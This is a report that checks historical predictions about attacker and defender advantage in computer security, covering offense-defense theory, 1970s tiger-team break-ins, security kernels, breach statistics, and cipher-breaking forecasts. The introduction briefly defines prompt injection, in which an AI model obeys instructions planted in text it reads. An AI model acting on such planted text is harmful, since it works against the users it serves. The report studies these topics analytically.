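# How well past predictions about attacker and defender advantage in security held up

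## How to check a prediction about attackers and defenders

For more than fifty years, computer security specialists have made sweeping forecasts about attackers and defenders. Some predicted that attackers would always win. Others said that a particular defence would permanently solve a problem such as message secrecy, computer viruses or junk email. People are now making both kinds of forecast again, this time about artificial intelligence. Many of these concern prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an AI model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The older forecasts have had time to come true or fail, but checking them takes care because "the attackers are winning" can mean several things, and two people who disagree about it may both be right.

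### The balance between offence and defence

The idea of an advantage comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states have more to fear from one another, and more reason to strike first, when attacking is easier than defending. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces that hold it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives an example from the scholar Sean Lynn-Jones in which a state needs $3 million of forces to beat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, so the balance is 3:1. Scholars often say that the European powers failed to foresee the long attrition of the First World War because they hadn't noticed that machine guns and barbed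 wire had shifted the balance towards the defender.

In land warfare, defenders usually have the advantage. The common belief is that attackers have it in computer security, but a literature review in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) found that scholars lean toward this view without having reached a consensus. Attackers have the advantage in computer security if, for most targets, breaking a system takes far fewer resources than protecting it. Defenders have the advantage if protecting most targets takes fewer resources than breaking them.

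The words "across most targets" matter because much of the scholarly disagreement is about them. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the balance can be assessed only for a specific operation between specific opponents. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment machinery. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the Iranian nuclear program back by less than three months. The expensive part was learning how the machinery worked, since much of that knowledge was in engineers' heads and not on any computer. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, replies that we can learn little about ordinary attacks from such an unusual one. Healey distinguishes five levels at which either side can have the advantage, from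 a single machine up to all attackers and defenders on the internet, and finds that attackers have had the advantage at the widest level for decades. These positions are compatible, because attackers can spend very little to find one poorly secured company among millions even if wrecking one well-guarded centrifuge is ruinously expensive.

### The vocabulary of flaws and defences

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner forbids. When the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it writes a patch, which is a correction that users install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about or use before the maker has a fix, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare. Organisations hire red teams, people with permission to attack a system, to find flaws before real attackers do.

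Patches repair flaws one at a time. A filter inspects what comes in and tries to recognise the bad items, like a doorman with a list of banned faces. A fix by design changes how the system is built so that a whole kind of attack becomes impossible or harmless. For example, a shop that keeps no card numbers has none for an intruder to steal. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, as when someone who knows about the doorman's list wears a disguise.

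### The standard arguments

Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders must close them all. Healey quotes this as the field's conventional wisdom, that the attacker "must find but one of possibly multiple vulnerabilities", and the security engineer Ross Anderson put numbers on it in a calculation about finding bugs. Lohn collected eight more arguments that attackers have the advantage. Attackers choose their victim, timing and goal. Defenders have to keep the service running while they repair it, and often need someone's approval first. Many victims also run the same software, so one flaw can expose many of them. In December 2021, a flaw in log4j, a widely used software component, affected hundreds of millions of devices.

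One flaw is seldom a whole attack, however. As Lohn points out, an intruder may have to pass a firewall, install software without alarming the antivirus program and then send data out without setting off a monitor. Suppose that there are five such stages and that the intruder passes each with a probability of 80 per cent. The chance of passing all five is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33 per cent, so most attempts fail. But an intruder who can make ten independent attempts has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. Someone who studies single attempts will report that the defences work, and someone who studies the whole year will report that the attackers got in. (The attempts are not really independent. A failed one may expose the intruder's tools, and defenders pass such discoveries on to one another.)

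Lohn also counts nine arguments that favor defenders. Defenders control their own networks, so they decide what to connect, what to leave out and where to put obstacles. They can watch everything that happens on those networks, and they can recover from an attack if they have kept backups or a way of working by hand. They also outnumber attackers, and what one defender learns can protect the rest. Healey emphasizes this last point most and recommends measures that protect many users through a single effort, such as the automatic updates that Microsoft sends to Windows computers.

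These arguments don't always hold either. An organisation can own a network without knowing it well, and Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking team at the US National Security Agency, as saying that his people put in the time to know a target's network better than its designers did. Monitoring everything also produces more data than a small organisation can read. Nearly every argument on both lists is true in some situation, so a forecast needs quantities as well as the lists.

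### How the balance shifts with effort

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance between attacker and defender changes when both sides spend more. They began with an example from land war. A country that walls off half its border gains very little protection, because an invader can go around the wall. Walling off the whole border gives much more than twice the protection. Their historical example is France's Maginot Line, which did not cover the Belgian frontier.

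They then applied the idea to software. Take a program with N vulnerabilities. The attacker and the defender both search it at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not are the attacker's zero-days. If the attacker spends effort A and the defender spends D, then

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The results below are for a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides.

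| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, and the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first. Once each side has found half the flaws, more searching helps the defender, because the two sides increasingly find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

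The same formula gives the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. To expect one zero-day, an attacker must spend 1.25 against a defender who spends 2, 2 against one who spends 5, and 5 against one who spends 8. The ratio starts to move in the defender's favour once the defender has found half of the ten flaws, but the attacker still spends less than the defender until about nine have been found. One forecaster could therefore see the defender's position improving while another sees attackers still ahead, even if both are looking at the same program.

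All this depends on Garfinkel and Dafoe's stated assumptions that the two sides discover flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it.

Dropping the assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently can make the prediction more favorable to defenders. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, attackers have fewer that only they know about. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects a large overlap when both sides review the same code with the same AI model, but also notes that attackers look in places that defenders' automatic testing is known to miss.

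The prediction depends more on the assumption that the number of flaws is fixed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that this matters in a related setting, where a defender keeps testing an AI system, repairs the flaws it finds and never loses an earlier repair. If the number of possible attacks is finite and each has some minimum chance of discovery in every round, the defender eventually covers them all. With ten attacks and a one-in-ten chance per round, the paper's bound guarantees complete coverage with 99 per cent probability after 70 rounds. If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender can still eventually cover each particular attack, even though some attack remains open at every moment.

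*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models new flaws that arrive continually and wait in a queue for repair while attackers gather around each one. In the main model, the average number of break-ins per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers around a flaw grows more slowly than the defender discovers flaws, and also more slowly than the defender clears the queue. In a numerical example where both sides improved by the same factor, patching kept up but discovery fell behind. The average still grew without limit, because a minority of flaws stayed open unusually long.

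The most practical objection to the model is the gap between finding a flaw and fixing it on every machine. Chauvin points out that a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install it is worse off than before. Many are slow to install patches, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Firms without such a policy may never reach the right-hand end of the curve, however good software makers become. The model gives good reason to expect a turning point in a stable, well-maintained system, but it cannot show where on the curve any real system is.

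### Three measures and a score

The security writer Bruce Schneier is often asked whether attackers or defenders are winning on the internet, and in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025) he admits to having only a "hand-wavy answer". Costs are the natural measure, but they are hard to observe. Lohn mentions estimates of the price of an offensive operation that differ by a factor of a million. Outcomes are easier to check, and three of them matter here.

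- Possibility: can a capable attacker still succeed?
- Frequency: how often do ordinary users suffer the attack?
- Harm: how large are the total losses?

Different measures of security often move in different directions. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) gathered figures from security companies and sorted them by threat, vulnerability and consequence. Intruders went undetected for more than 400 days in 2011 and now go undetected for about a dozen. The share of tested applications free of the best-known serious web flaws rose from 32 per cent in 2020 to 52 per cent in 2025. Yet companies report about 6.5 times as many incidents per quarter as in 2008, and the median loss per incident is about fifteen times higher. The trend in frequency also depends on which companies are counted, since the largest have become a third less likely to suffer an incident and small ones twice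 as likely.

A rise in attack counts can also have more than one explanation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an increase in observed attacks could reflect help from AI or better detection. Google saw attackers use 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50 per cent more than the year before. Healey and Jain write that this could be bad news or could mean that better defences had closed the easier ways in.

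A prediction can be right by one measure and wrong by another, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 2010 the chief engineer of a lock company predicts that a new hotel key card will end burglary with copied cards by 2015. In 2014 university researchers copy the card in an afternoon with $2,000 of equipment. Meanwhile, burglaries with copied cards fall from 5,000 a year to 50, but the remaining thieves pick guests with jewels, so yearly losses drop only from $10 million to $9 million. The prediction was wrong about whether such burglary would remain possible, right about its frequency for nearly every guest, and wrong about the harm. A rival who said in 2010 that any card can be copied was also right, but a hotel owner who took this to mean that burglaries would rise would have been badly misled.

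For each of the eight cases that follow, this report records who made the prediction, when, by what deadline and on what reasoning, then compares the prediction with what happened on the three measures. Each case ends with a score line. The one for the key card would be "End of burglary with copied cards, predicted in 2010 for 2015; failed on possibility, held on frequency, failed on harm." The record includes the reasoning because a forecast can come true by luck, and only sound reasoning helps with the next one. Where the expert gave no deadline, the report checks the prediction against the evidence up to December 2026. This is harder on some forecasts than on others, because a single break-in refutes "nobody will ever break this", while no number of break-ins can prove that attackers will win for ever.

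Each case had to include a dated expert prediction and an outcome that can be checked, which excludes many vaguer claims. The remaining cases are not a random sample, because people tend to remember bold forecasts, especially those that were badly wrong, and forget modest ones that were right, such as an engineer's prediction that a problem would get somewhat better. A raw count of hits and misses among famous predictions will therefore probably make experts look worse than they were, and the final tally has to correct for that.

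## The 1970s verdict that no computer system could withstand attack

For most of the 1960s, organisations protected sensitive computers physically. *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* (Weissman, 1969) describes how they limited who could enter the computer room and shielded the equipment to stop eavesdroppers from picking up its electromagnetic radiation. The computer ran one job at a time, so operators could keep secret work separate from ordinary work by running the two at different hours.

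Time-sharing removed this protection. A time-sharing computer switches between many people's programs so quickly that each user seems to have the machine to themselves. Sharing made expensive hardware far cheaper to use, and by 1967 the US government was buying more and more of these systems. But secret and unclassified programs were now in memory at the same time, separated only by software, and some users were at terminals miles away. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to work out which safeguards would be enough.

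### What the task force and the red teams found

In *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), Ware's Defense Science Board task force concluded that existing technology could make a system acceptably secure if every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on protected lines, but not if some users had no clearance and their terminals and lines were unguarded. The task force advised against putting secrets on such an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of leaks. It added that designers were still on "the steep part of the learning curve", so its verdict applied to the computers of 1970 and not to all future ones.

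Two years later, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an Air Force panel's blunter view that the hardware and software of the day were "totally inadequate to withstand malicious attack", because the designers had guarded only against accidents. Red teams, then called tiger teams, had tried to break into several systems, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded.

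The weak point was the operating system, the program that manages the machine for all its users. Most computers confined each user's program to its own section of memory. But the program needed the operating system for certain jobs, such as reading a file, and the hardware usually didn't check which memory the operating system used while doing them. A user who could trick the operating system into a mistake could therefore reach everything on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) put the size of these systems at 100,000 instructions or more, far too many for anyone to check. Networks increased the danger because computers tended to trust requests from one another, so someone who took over one machine could use it to collect secrets from the rest.

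The Air Force could protect secret work by restricting who used its computers, but this was expensive. It was buying separate computers for secret work or getting security clearances for everyone who used a shared one, and Anderson's panel estimated that this wasted about $100 million a year. Two Air Force commands expected less than one per cent of the data on their planned systems to be classified, yet they had to protect the whole system because of it.

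The panel also estimated what it would cost to improve one type of computer system and what an attacker would then have to spend to break into it.

| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrites selected parts | $1.5 million to $2.5 million | $100,000 to $250,000 |
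| Redesigns and rebuilds it | $10 million | attack blocked |

On these figures, spending $500,000 on repairs raised the attacker's costs by only $5,000, or one cent per dollar. The numbers were rough estimates, but the panel had a real case to support the repair figure. After a successful break-in, the owner and the manufacturer of one large system had spent 10 to 15 person-years making over 250 changes. A second team then broke in with less than a week's work.

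Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had managed Anderson's study, published the most detailed evidence in *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979). He described only tests he had taken part in, and in every one the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM computer that held sensitive purchasing data, the team asked for the password file by name and the machine printed it. A General Electric system at the Pentagon left a copy of its passwords in memory, where any user could print them.

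Multics, a Honeywell system, had the best security design the team had seen. It checked that a user's request was allowed and then carried it out, but the user could change the request between the two steps. After Honeywell fixed all the flaws the team had reported, the team got in again through a new flaw the fixes had created. The team also hid a backdoor of fewer than ten instructions in Honeywell's master copy of the system, and Honeywell then sent copies to every customer. Honeywell couldn't find the backdoor even after the team explained how it worked.

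Schell concluded that "few if any contemporary computer security controls have prevented a tiger team" from easily getting any information it wanted. He was arguing for the revival of a research programme that the Air Force had cancelled, so he was not neutral. His cases also all came from systems that the military used or was considering. But business journalists were hearing the same thing. EDP Analyzer's *The Security of Managers' Information* (1979) relayed hearsay that nearly every carefully planned break-in test had succeeded, which suggests that the problem wasn't confined to the Air Force.

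Schell's experience is also relevant to Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that a system has a fixed number of flaws. He observed that new teams tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could, and that the repairs were likely to be faulty. A defender may therefore spend years on repairs without nearing the point where further searching starts to help.

### What the verdict predicted

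*Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024) cites the statements of 1970, 1972 and 1979 as evidence that attackers have had the upper hand for decades. It places the years before about 1970 near the defenders' end of its scale, and shows the advantage shifting to attackers as remote terminals and then networks spread. This is a fair description of the period, but the verdict was narrower as a forecast than it sounds, because Ware, Anderson and Schell all limited it to "contemporary" technology. None of them wrote that computers would always be breakable, and Anderson's panel called the problem "neither hopeless nor solved".

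Their actual forecasts were conditional. Anderson and Schell expected that finding and patching flaws would keep failing, and that the computer industry would not solve the problem unprompted. Anderson warned that the problem would get worse as enemies noticed how little effort a break-in took. But both also predicted that a different kind of design would stop the attacks.

### The security kernel

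That design starts from the idea of a guard who checks every request. Whenever any program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the guard looks up whether the person running it has permission. Anderson's panel set three conditions:

- nobody can tamper with the guard;
- every request has to go through it, including those from the operating system;
- it is small enough for people to test and analyse completely.

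The panel called the software part of this guard a security kernel. If the kernel is correct, secrets stay protected even if the rest of the operating system is full of mistakes or contains a planted backdoor. This design makes most flaws harmless, so nobody has to find them.

To show that a kernel is correct, its designers write the access rules as mathematics, prove that no program can leak a secret if the computer follows the rules, and then show that the code does follow them. Schell called the design "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never imagined, but in the 1970s the evidence about the code was weaker than the proof about the rules. A prototype of about 1,000 instructions ran on a small commercial computer in 1974. Its builders had verified the design mathematically, but for the code they relied mainly on careful engineering and testing. A tiger team tried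 to break in and failed. Schell rightly mentions this only in passing, since he argued in the same article that a failed attack does not prove a system secure.

The Air Force ordered an end to the programme in August 1976, after $8 million of work and with about $10 million and four years of work remaining. According to Schell, officials overestimated the chance that industry would solve the problem, and they wanted to see examples of enemy agents caught in the act before they paid for a defence. He thought this was the wrong test because a good intruder would leave no trace, and his own team had deleted its activities from the Multics log. A version of Multics that made all the kernel's checks ran less than one per cent slower, so speed was not the obstacle. Other groups went on building kernels, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began certifying secure computers, but only a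 handful of products ever reached its highest grade.

The missing proof about the code came in 2009, when Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a computer-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel do exactly what their specification requires. Later proofs showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading or altering one another's data. In a US military research programme, a red team that already controlled one part of the software on an unmanned helicopter could not reach the flight controls from there.

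These results support the optimistic forecast, within limits. The seL4 proofs assume, as Anderson's panel did, that the hardware works properly, but in 2018 researchers showed with the Spectre attacks that many processors leak data through the shortcuts they take to run faster. A kernel also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a stranger, or an application from misusing data it is allowed to hold. Above all, most people never got a verified kernel. Company desktops and servers still mostly run operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code, far more than the systems whose size had alarmed Anderson.

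### Fifty years of evidence

To help test the verdict on these ordinary systems, we can use the changes that Healey and Jain said in July 2025 they would expect in each of their three groups of figures if defenders were gaining. Under threat, attackers would switch to harder methods, replace their tools more often and be caught sooner. Under vulnerability, software would have fewer serious flaws and its users would fix them faster. Under consequence, there would be fewer incidents and smaller losses.

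Most of their figures come from companies that sell security services. Mandiant, which Google owns, investigates break-ins for clients. Veracode scans customers' software for flaws, and Cobalt attacks customers' systems with their permission. Cyentia is a research firm that analyses records of incidents and losses.

| Group | Measure | Earlier | Later | Whose data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Time before a victim detects an intruder | over 400 days (2011) | about a dozen days (2025) | Mandiant |
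| Threat | Time attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed flaw | 63 days (2018) | 5 days (2023) | Google |
| Vulnerability | Scanned applications free of the best-known serious web flaws | 32% (2020) | 52% (2025) | Veracode |
| Vulnerability | Median time to fix serious flaws found in tests | 112 days (2017) | 37 days (2024) | Cobalt |
| Consequence | Incidents that companies report per quarter | 1 (index, 2008) | about 6.5 (2025) | Cyentia |
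| Consequence | Median loss per incident | 1 (index, 2008) | about 15 (2025) | Cyentia |

The threat and vulnerability figures mostly favour defenders, and Google has also halved the number of memory-safety flaws in Android. Healey and Jain even count the fall in the time attackers take to exploit a flaw, from 63 days to five, as good news, because attackers may be hurrying to beat the patch. But faster attacks leave a company that needs a month to install a patch more exposed.

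The consequences of attacks, by contrast, have worsened. Adjusted for inflation, the median loss has grown nearly eightfold as a share of the victim's revenue. A "typical" firm is 3.7 times as likely to suffer an incident as in 2008. (The likelihood only doubled for small firms and fell for those with revenues above $1 billion, so either medium-sized firms fared much worse or Cyentia measured these figures differently.) But insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents have fallen, and ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's files and demand payment, took in 35 per cent less in 2024 even though they hit near-record numbers of victims.

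### How far to trust the figures

Detection times are the defenders' best result, but they could mislead in two ways. First, ransomware gangs announce themselves, so more ransomware shortens average detection times even if defenders are no more watchful. Healey suspected in 2021 that this explained much of the improvement, but by the time of *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* (Healey, 2024), he had concluded that the improvement remained after allowing for ransomware. The second problem is unresolved, because the average leaves out intruders who are never found, and the most skilful spies are probably the most likely to be missing.

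Veracode's figures cover applications whose owners pay to have them scanned, and these owners may care more about security than most. The incident counts have the opposite fault, since they can rise without any rise in crime. Companies notice more break-ins than they used to, and more laws require them to report these. Healey pointed out in 2024 that operators of critical infrastructure would soon have to report incidents to US authorities, which will add previously hidden incidents to the record. Companies also own many more computers than in 2008, and counting incidents per company doesn't adjust for this. The size of the rise is also uncertain, as Healey and Jain give it in one place as 6.5 times and in another as an increase of 650 per cent, which would be 7.5 times.

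Healey and Jain answer that their project "is about public policy, not science", and that a trend is more credible when several companies find it in separate data. In their slides, Healey and colleagues call the indicators "good enough for now". That is reasonable for the direction of a trend, but agreement among companies can't correct for a blind spot they all share, such as intrusions that nobody detects.

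Newer data are less favourable to defenders. Verizon pools records from many organisations into a yearly report, and the *2026 DBIR* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, the most it has ever examined. That total partly depends on who contributes, so the proportions are more useful. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (Verizon, 2026) reports that 31 per cent of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, which put flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years. The share had been 20 per cent a year earlier, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026), which also attributes part of the fall in password theft to a change in Verizon's method.

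On Healey and Jain's list, this shift counts in the defenders' favour, because attackers who can no longer log in with a stolen password have to hack their way in. But it helps defenders only if hacking is still harder, which other figures in the same Verizon report give reason to doubt. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, highlights two of them: the median organisation had about 50 per cent more critical flaws to fix than the year before, and the time to fix them fully rose from 32 days to 43. Cobalt's customers had been getting faster, so either the trend has reversed or companies fix what their own testers find sooner than they install other people's patches. Breaches that involved a supplier or other third party rose by 60 per cent, to 48 per cent of the total.

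Ransomware is again the exception. Both payouts and the share of victims willing to pay have continued to fall, a trend discussed in CIS's *Episode 188*. All these figures are already somewhat old. The period covered, November 2024 to October 2025 according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), ended well before the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

### Why defences can improve while losses rise

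Suppose a firm had 100 computers in 2008, each with a one per cent chance of a break-in every year, so it could expect one incident a year. By 2025 it has 1,000 computers, phones and online accounts, and better software has cut the chance for each to half a per cent, so it can expect five. If each incident costs four times as much as in 2008, because the firm can no longer take orders or pay staff without its computers, its yearly losses are 20 times higher even though each device or account is half as likely to be broken into. The numbers are invented, but having more systems to attack and costlier incidents is probably a large part of what happened.

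Attackers also found better ways to make money. Before cryptocurrencies, a criminal who broke into a hospital or a small factory often had little to sell. Ransomware made almost any organisation worth attacking, because the victim would pay to get its files back. Healey and Jain suggest that better defences may have added to the damage by driving out weaker gangs and leaving the more dangerous ones. The fall in ransomware income is some evidence that this business has limits.

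The improvement has also been unequal. Large companies can afford specialists who watch their networks day and night, while a dentist's office with the same software cannot. Large companies still depend on small suppliers and are exposed to their weaknesses, which would fit the rise in third-party breaches. Healey noted in 2021 that most of the reasons experts gave in 1991 for the attackers' advantage still applied, after trillions of dollars of spending.

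Anderson and Schell were therefore right about the systems that most people went on using. Manufacturers kept patching, capable attackers kept getting in, and the damage grew as companies put more of their business on connected computers. Anderson's worst fear, a "big catastrophe" that would endanger national security or provoke a war, has not happened, as far as is publicly known. Their reasoning was also sound, because they identified a cause, too much code with too much power, that would persist until someone changed the design. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the verdict in 1979 that security spending was pointless, as the record of the largest companies shows.

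Predictions from 1970 to 1979 that attackers would keep breaking into ordinary shared and networked computers had no deadline. By December 2026, they had held up on whether break-ins were possible, how often they happened (except at the largest companies), and whether they did harm. Predictions from 1972 to 1979 that such break-ins would end on computers with a verified security kernel also had no deadline. They have held up so far on whether break-ins are possible, within the limits of the proofs, but are untested on frequency and harm because so few people use such a kernel.

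## Encryption: ciphers said to be safe for ages and ciphers said to be doomed

Encryption can still protect a file that an intruder copies from a badly protected computer, as long as the key is somewhere else. It scrambles a message using a cipher, a method that may be public, and a key, a secret number. In this section, the defender is whoever encrypts the message, and the attacker is anyone who tries to read it without the defender's permission, including a police officer with a warrant. Experts have made bold forecasts about both sides, several with numbers.

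Edgar Allan Poe invited newspaper readers to send him ciphers and, by his own account, solved nearly all of them. In 1841 he wrote that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve". This was a good rule for the ciphers his readers sent, because most of them replaced each letter with another symbol. The most common symbol probably stood for E, and a patient person could work out the rest.

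The claim that every cipher can be broken was wrong. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that nobody can break the one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length that the sender never uses again. An attacker who tried every key would produce every possible message of that length and couldn't tell which was the real one. Few people use the one-time pad, because both sides must first share a secret key as long as all the messages they will send.

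### Why longer keys changed the arithmetic

Modern ciphers use short keys and have no such proof. They rely on the number of keys an attacker would have to try in a brute-force search, which tests every possible key. Each bit added to the key doubles that number. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. A 128-bit key has 2^128, which is 2^72 times as many. A machine that could try every 56-bit key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

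Few defences in any field take as little effort, relative to the attack they prevent, as a longer encryption key. AES, the standard cipher for most stored files and web traffic, needs about 40 per cent more computation with a 256-bit key than with a 128-bit one, while the attacker's search becomes 2^128 times longer. By contrast, with the operating-system repairs that Anderson's panel priced, the owner spent far more than the attacker.

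But this holds only if the attacker has to try the keys one by one. An attacker may instead find a mathematical shortcut, steal the key, or read the message before the sender encrypts it. Most of the failed forecasts below were wrong because the forecasters overlooked one of these routes.

### The RSA-129 challenge

RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is a public-key cipher. The recipient publishes a number that anyone can use to encrypt messages, which only the recipient is meant to be able to decrypt. The number is the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor it, meaning find those primes, can read the messages.

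In August 1977 *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number and a message encrypted with it. RSA's inventors offered $100 to the first person to decode the message, and were confident that "with such a huge modulus the message will never be recovered". One of them, Rivest, had estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years.

Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored the number 17 years later, in April 1994, and described the work in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (the title is the decoded message). About 600 volunteers ran the program on more than 1,600 machines for some 220 days, and a parallel computer then needed 45 hours to combine the results.

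Rivest's estimate failed because of better mathematics, not faster computers. He had already assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder in a billionth of a second, which Atkins and colleagues thought in 1994 "might just be feasible". They calculated that a newer method, run on the same machine, would have a fair chance of factoring the number in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's figure.

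The fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 took a number of steps that grew with the square root of the smaller prime, about 10^32 for a 63-digit prime. Atkins and colleagues suspect that Rivest used this method but made an error of a factor of ten, and that the correct figure was four quadrillion years. Rivest couldn't remember how he had calculated his estimate.

The 1994 team used the quadratic sieve, which looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target number. For example, 10² and 3² both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 91. So 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), and its factors are 7 and 13. Such a pair is too hard to find directly for a 129-digit number, so the program collected over eight million partial results and combined them into pairs of squares. Separate computers can collect these results independently, so volunteers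 could do most of the work over the internet.

Rivest's estimate was explicitly about the best method known in 1977, and for that method it was at most ten times too high. The mistake was to conclude "never" from it, which assumed that nobody would find a better method. In 1976 the mathematician Richard Guy had similarly said he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored numbers of about 80 digits before the end of the century. Researchers had factored numbers of 116 and 120 digits even before RSA-129 was factored.

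Atkins and colleagues concluded that it was "better to avoid making any firm prediction" about the 512-bit (155-digit) RSA keys then in common use. They estimated that their own method would need at least 500,000 mips years to factor a 512-bit number, where one mips year is a year's work for a computer that performs a million instructions a second. But they warned that a newer method might do better. In 1999 another team used the newer method to factor a 512-bit number in about 8,000 mips years.

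RSA remained in use after the challenge because its users could move to longer keys. The usual minimum is now 2,048 bits, or 617 digits, while the largest RSA challenge number researchers had factored by 2020 had 829 bits.

### The price of breaking DES

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with a 56-bit key, in 1977. That June the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that the key was too short. They estimated that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would cost $20 million. The National Bureau of Standards, which had issued DES, disputed the estimate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights non-profit, settled the matter by building a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

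| | Diffie and Hellman's design (1977) | EFF's machine (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | under $250,000 |
| Chips | 1 million | about 1,800 |
| Keys tested per second | 1 trillion | about 90 billion |
| Time to try every key | 20 hours | about 9 days |

Diffie and Hellman were right that a machine to break DES was feasible, but building one in 1977 would probably have cost far more than their estimate of $20 million. The EFF's machine, built two decades later, tested only about seven times as many keys per second per dollar as their design, even though chips had improved more than a thousandfold. Some of that gap reflects the expense of building a single machine.

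The error hardly mattered, because if the price of computing halves every 18 months to two years, a price estimate that is ten times too low puts a forecast off by only five to seven years. An error of this size does little harm to a brute-force forecast because hardware improves at a steady rate. Rivest's forecast depended instead on whether mathematicians would have a new idea, which he could not have predicted from a trend.

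There is no public evidence that criminals ever searched for DES keys on a large scale. Banks switched to applying DES three times with different keys, and AES replaced DES as the government standard in 2001. Weak encryption has done serious harm where owners kept using it after the warnings. Starting in 2005, thieves stole about 45 million card numbers from the American retailer TJX. They reportedly got in through a shop's wireless network, which used a form of encryption that researchers had broken in 2001.

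### How many new ciphers survive

In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly enough to break RSA at any practical key length. Nobody is known to have built one that large. But a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once such a machine exists, so anyone whose secrets must last for decades has to change ciphers before then. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore ran a public contest for post-quantum ciphers, which run on ordinary computers but are meant to resist quantum ones.

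The contest provides a base rate for how often designers' security claims fail, which is rare in this field. The designers of every entry claimed that it would resist attack, and other cryptographers spent years trying to prove them wrong. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted the results for all 69 entries that NIST posted in 2017. Attackers broke 20 of them, or 29 per cent, in the first round, which ended in January 2019. By December 2023 they had broken about half, including about a quarter of the entries still unbroken after the first round and more than a third of those that NIST chose for the second.

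So NIST's picks did worse than the whole group of survivors they came from. This may be weak evidence about NIST's judgement, because researchers have more reason to attack a cipher that might become a standard than one that has been dropped. Bernstein is also not a neutral observer, since he had helped to design several entries and was in a legal dispute with NIST over its records.

Bernstein counts an entry as broken if someone has publicly shown that its smallest version is easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key. Many of these attacks are still far from practical, and a larger key would defeat some of them. But he also treats every doubtful case as safe, and warns that the true failure rate could be much higher.

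Some of the breaks were total. In February 2022 a researcher showed that a laptop could recover a key in a weekend for Rainbow, a third-round finalist. That July NIST advanced the cipher SIKE to the fourth round, and a few weeks later two Belgian mathematicians published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE had survived more than four years of public scrutiny. The attack relied on a 1997 theorem that SIKE's designers had not thought relevant.

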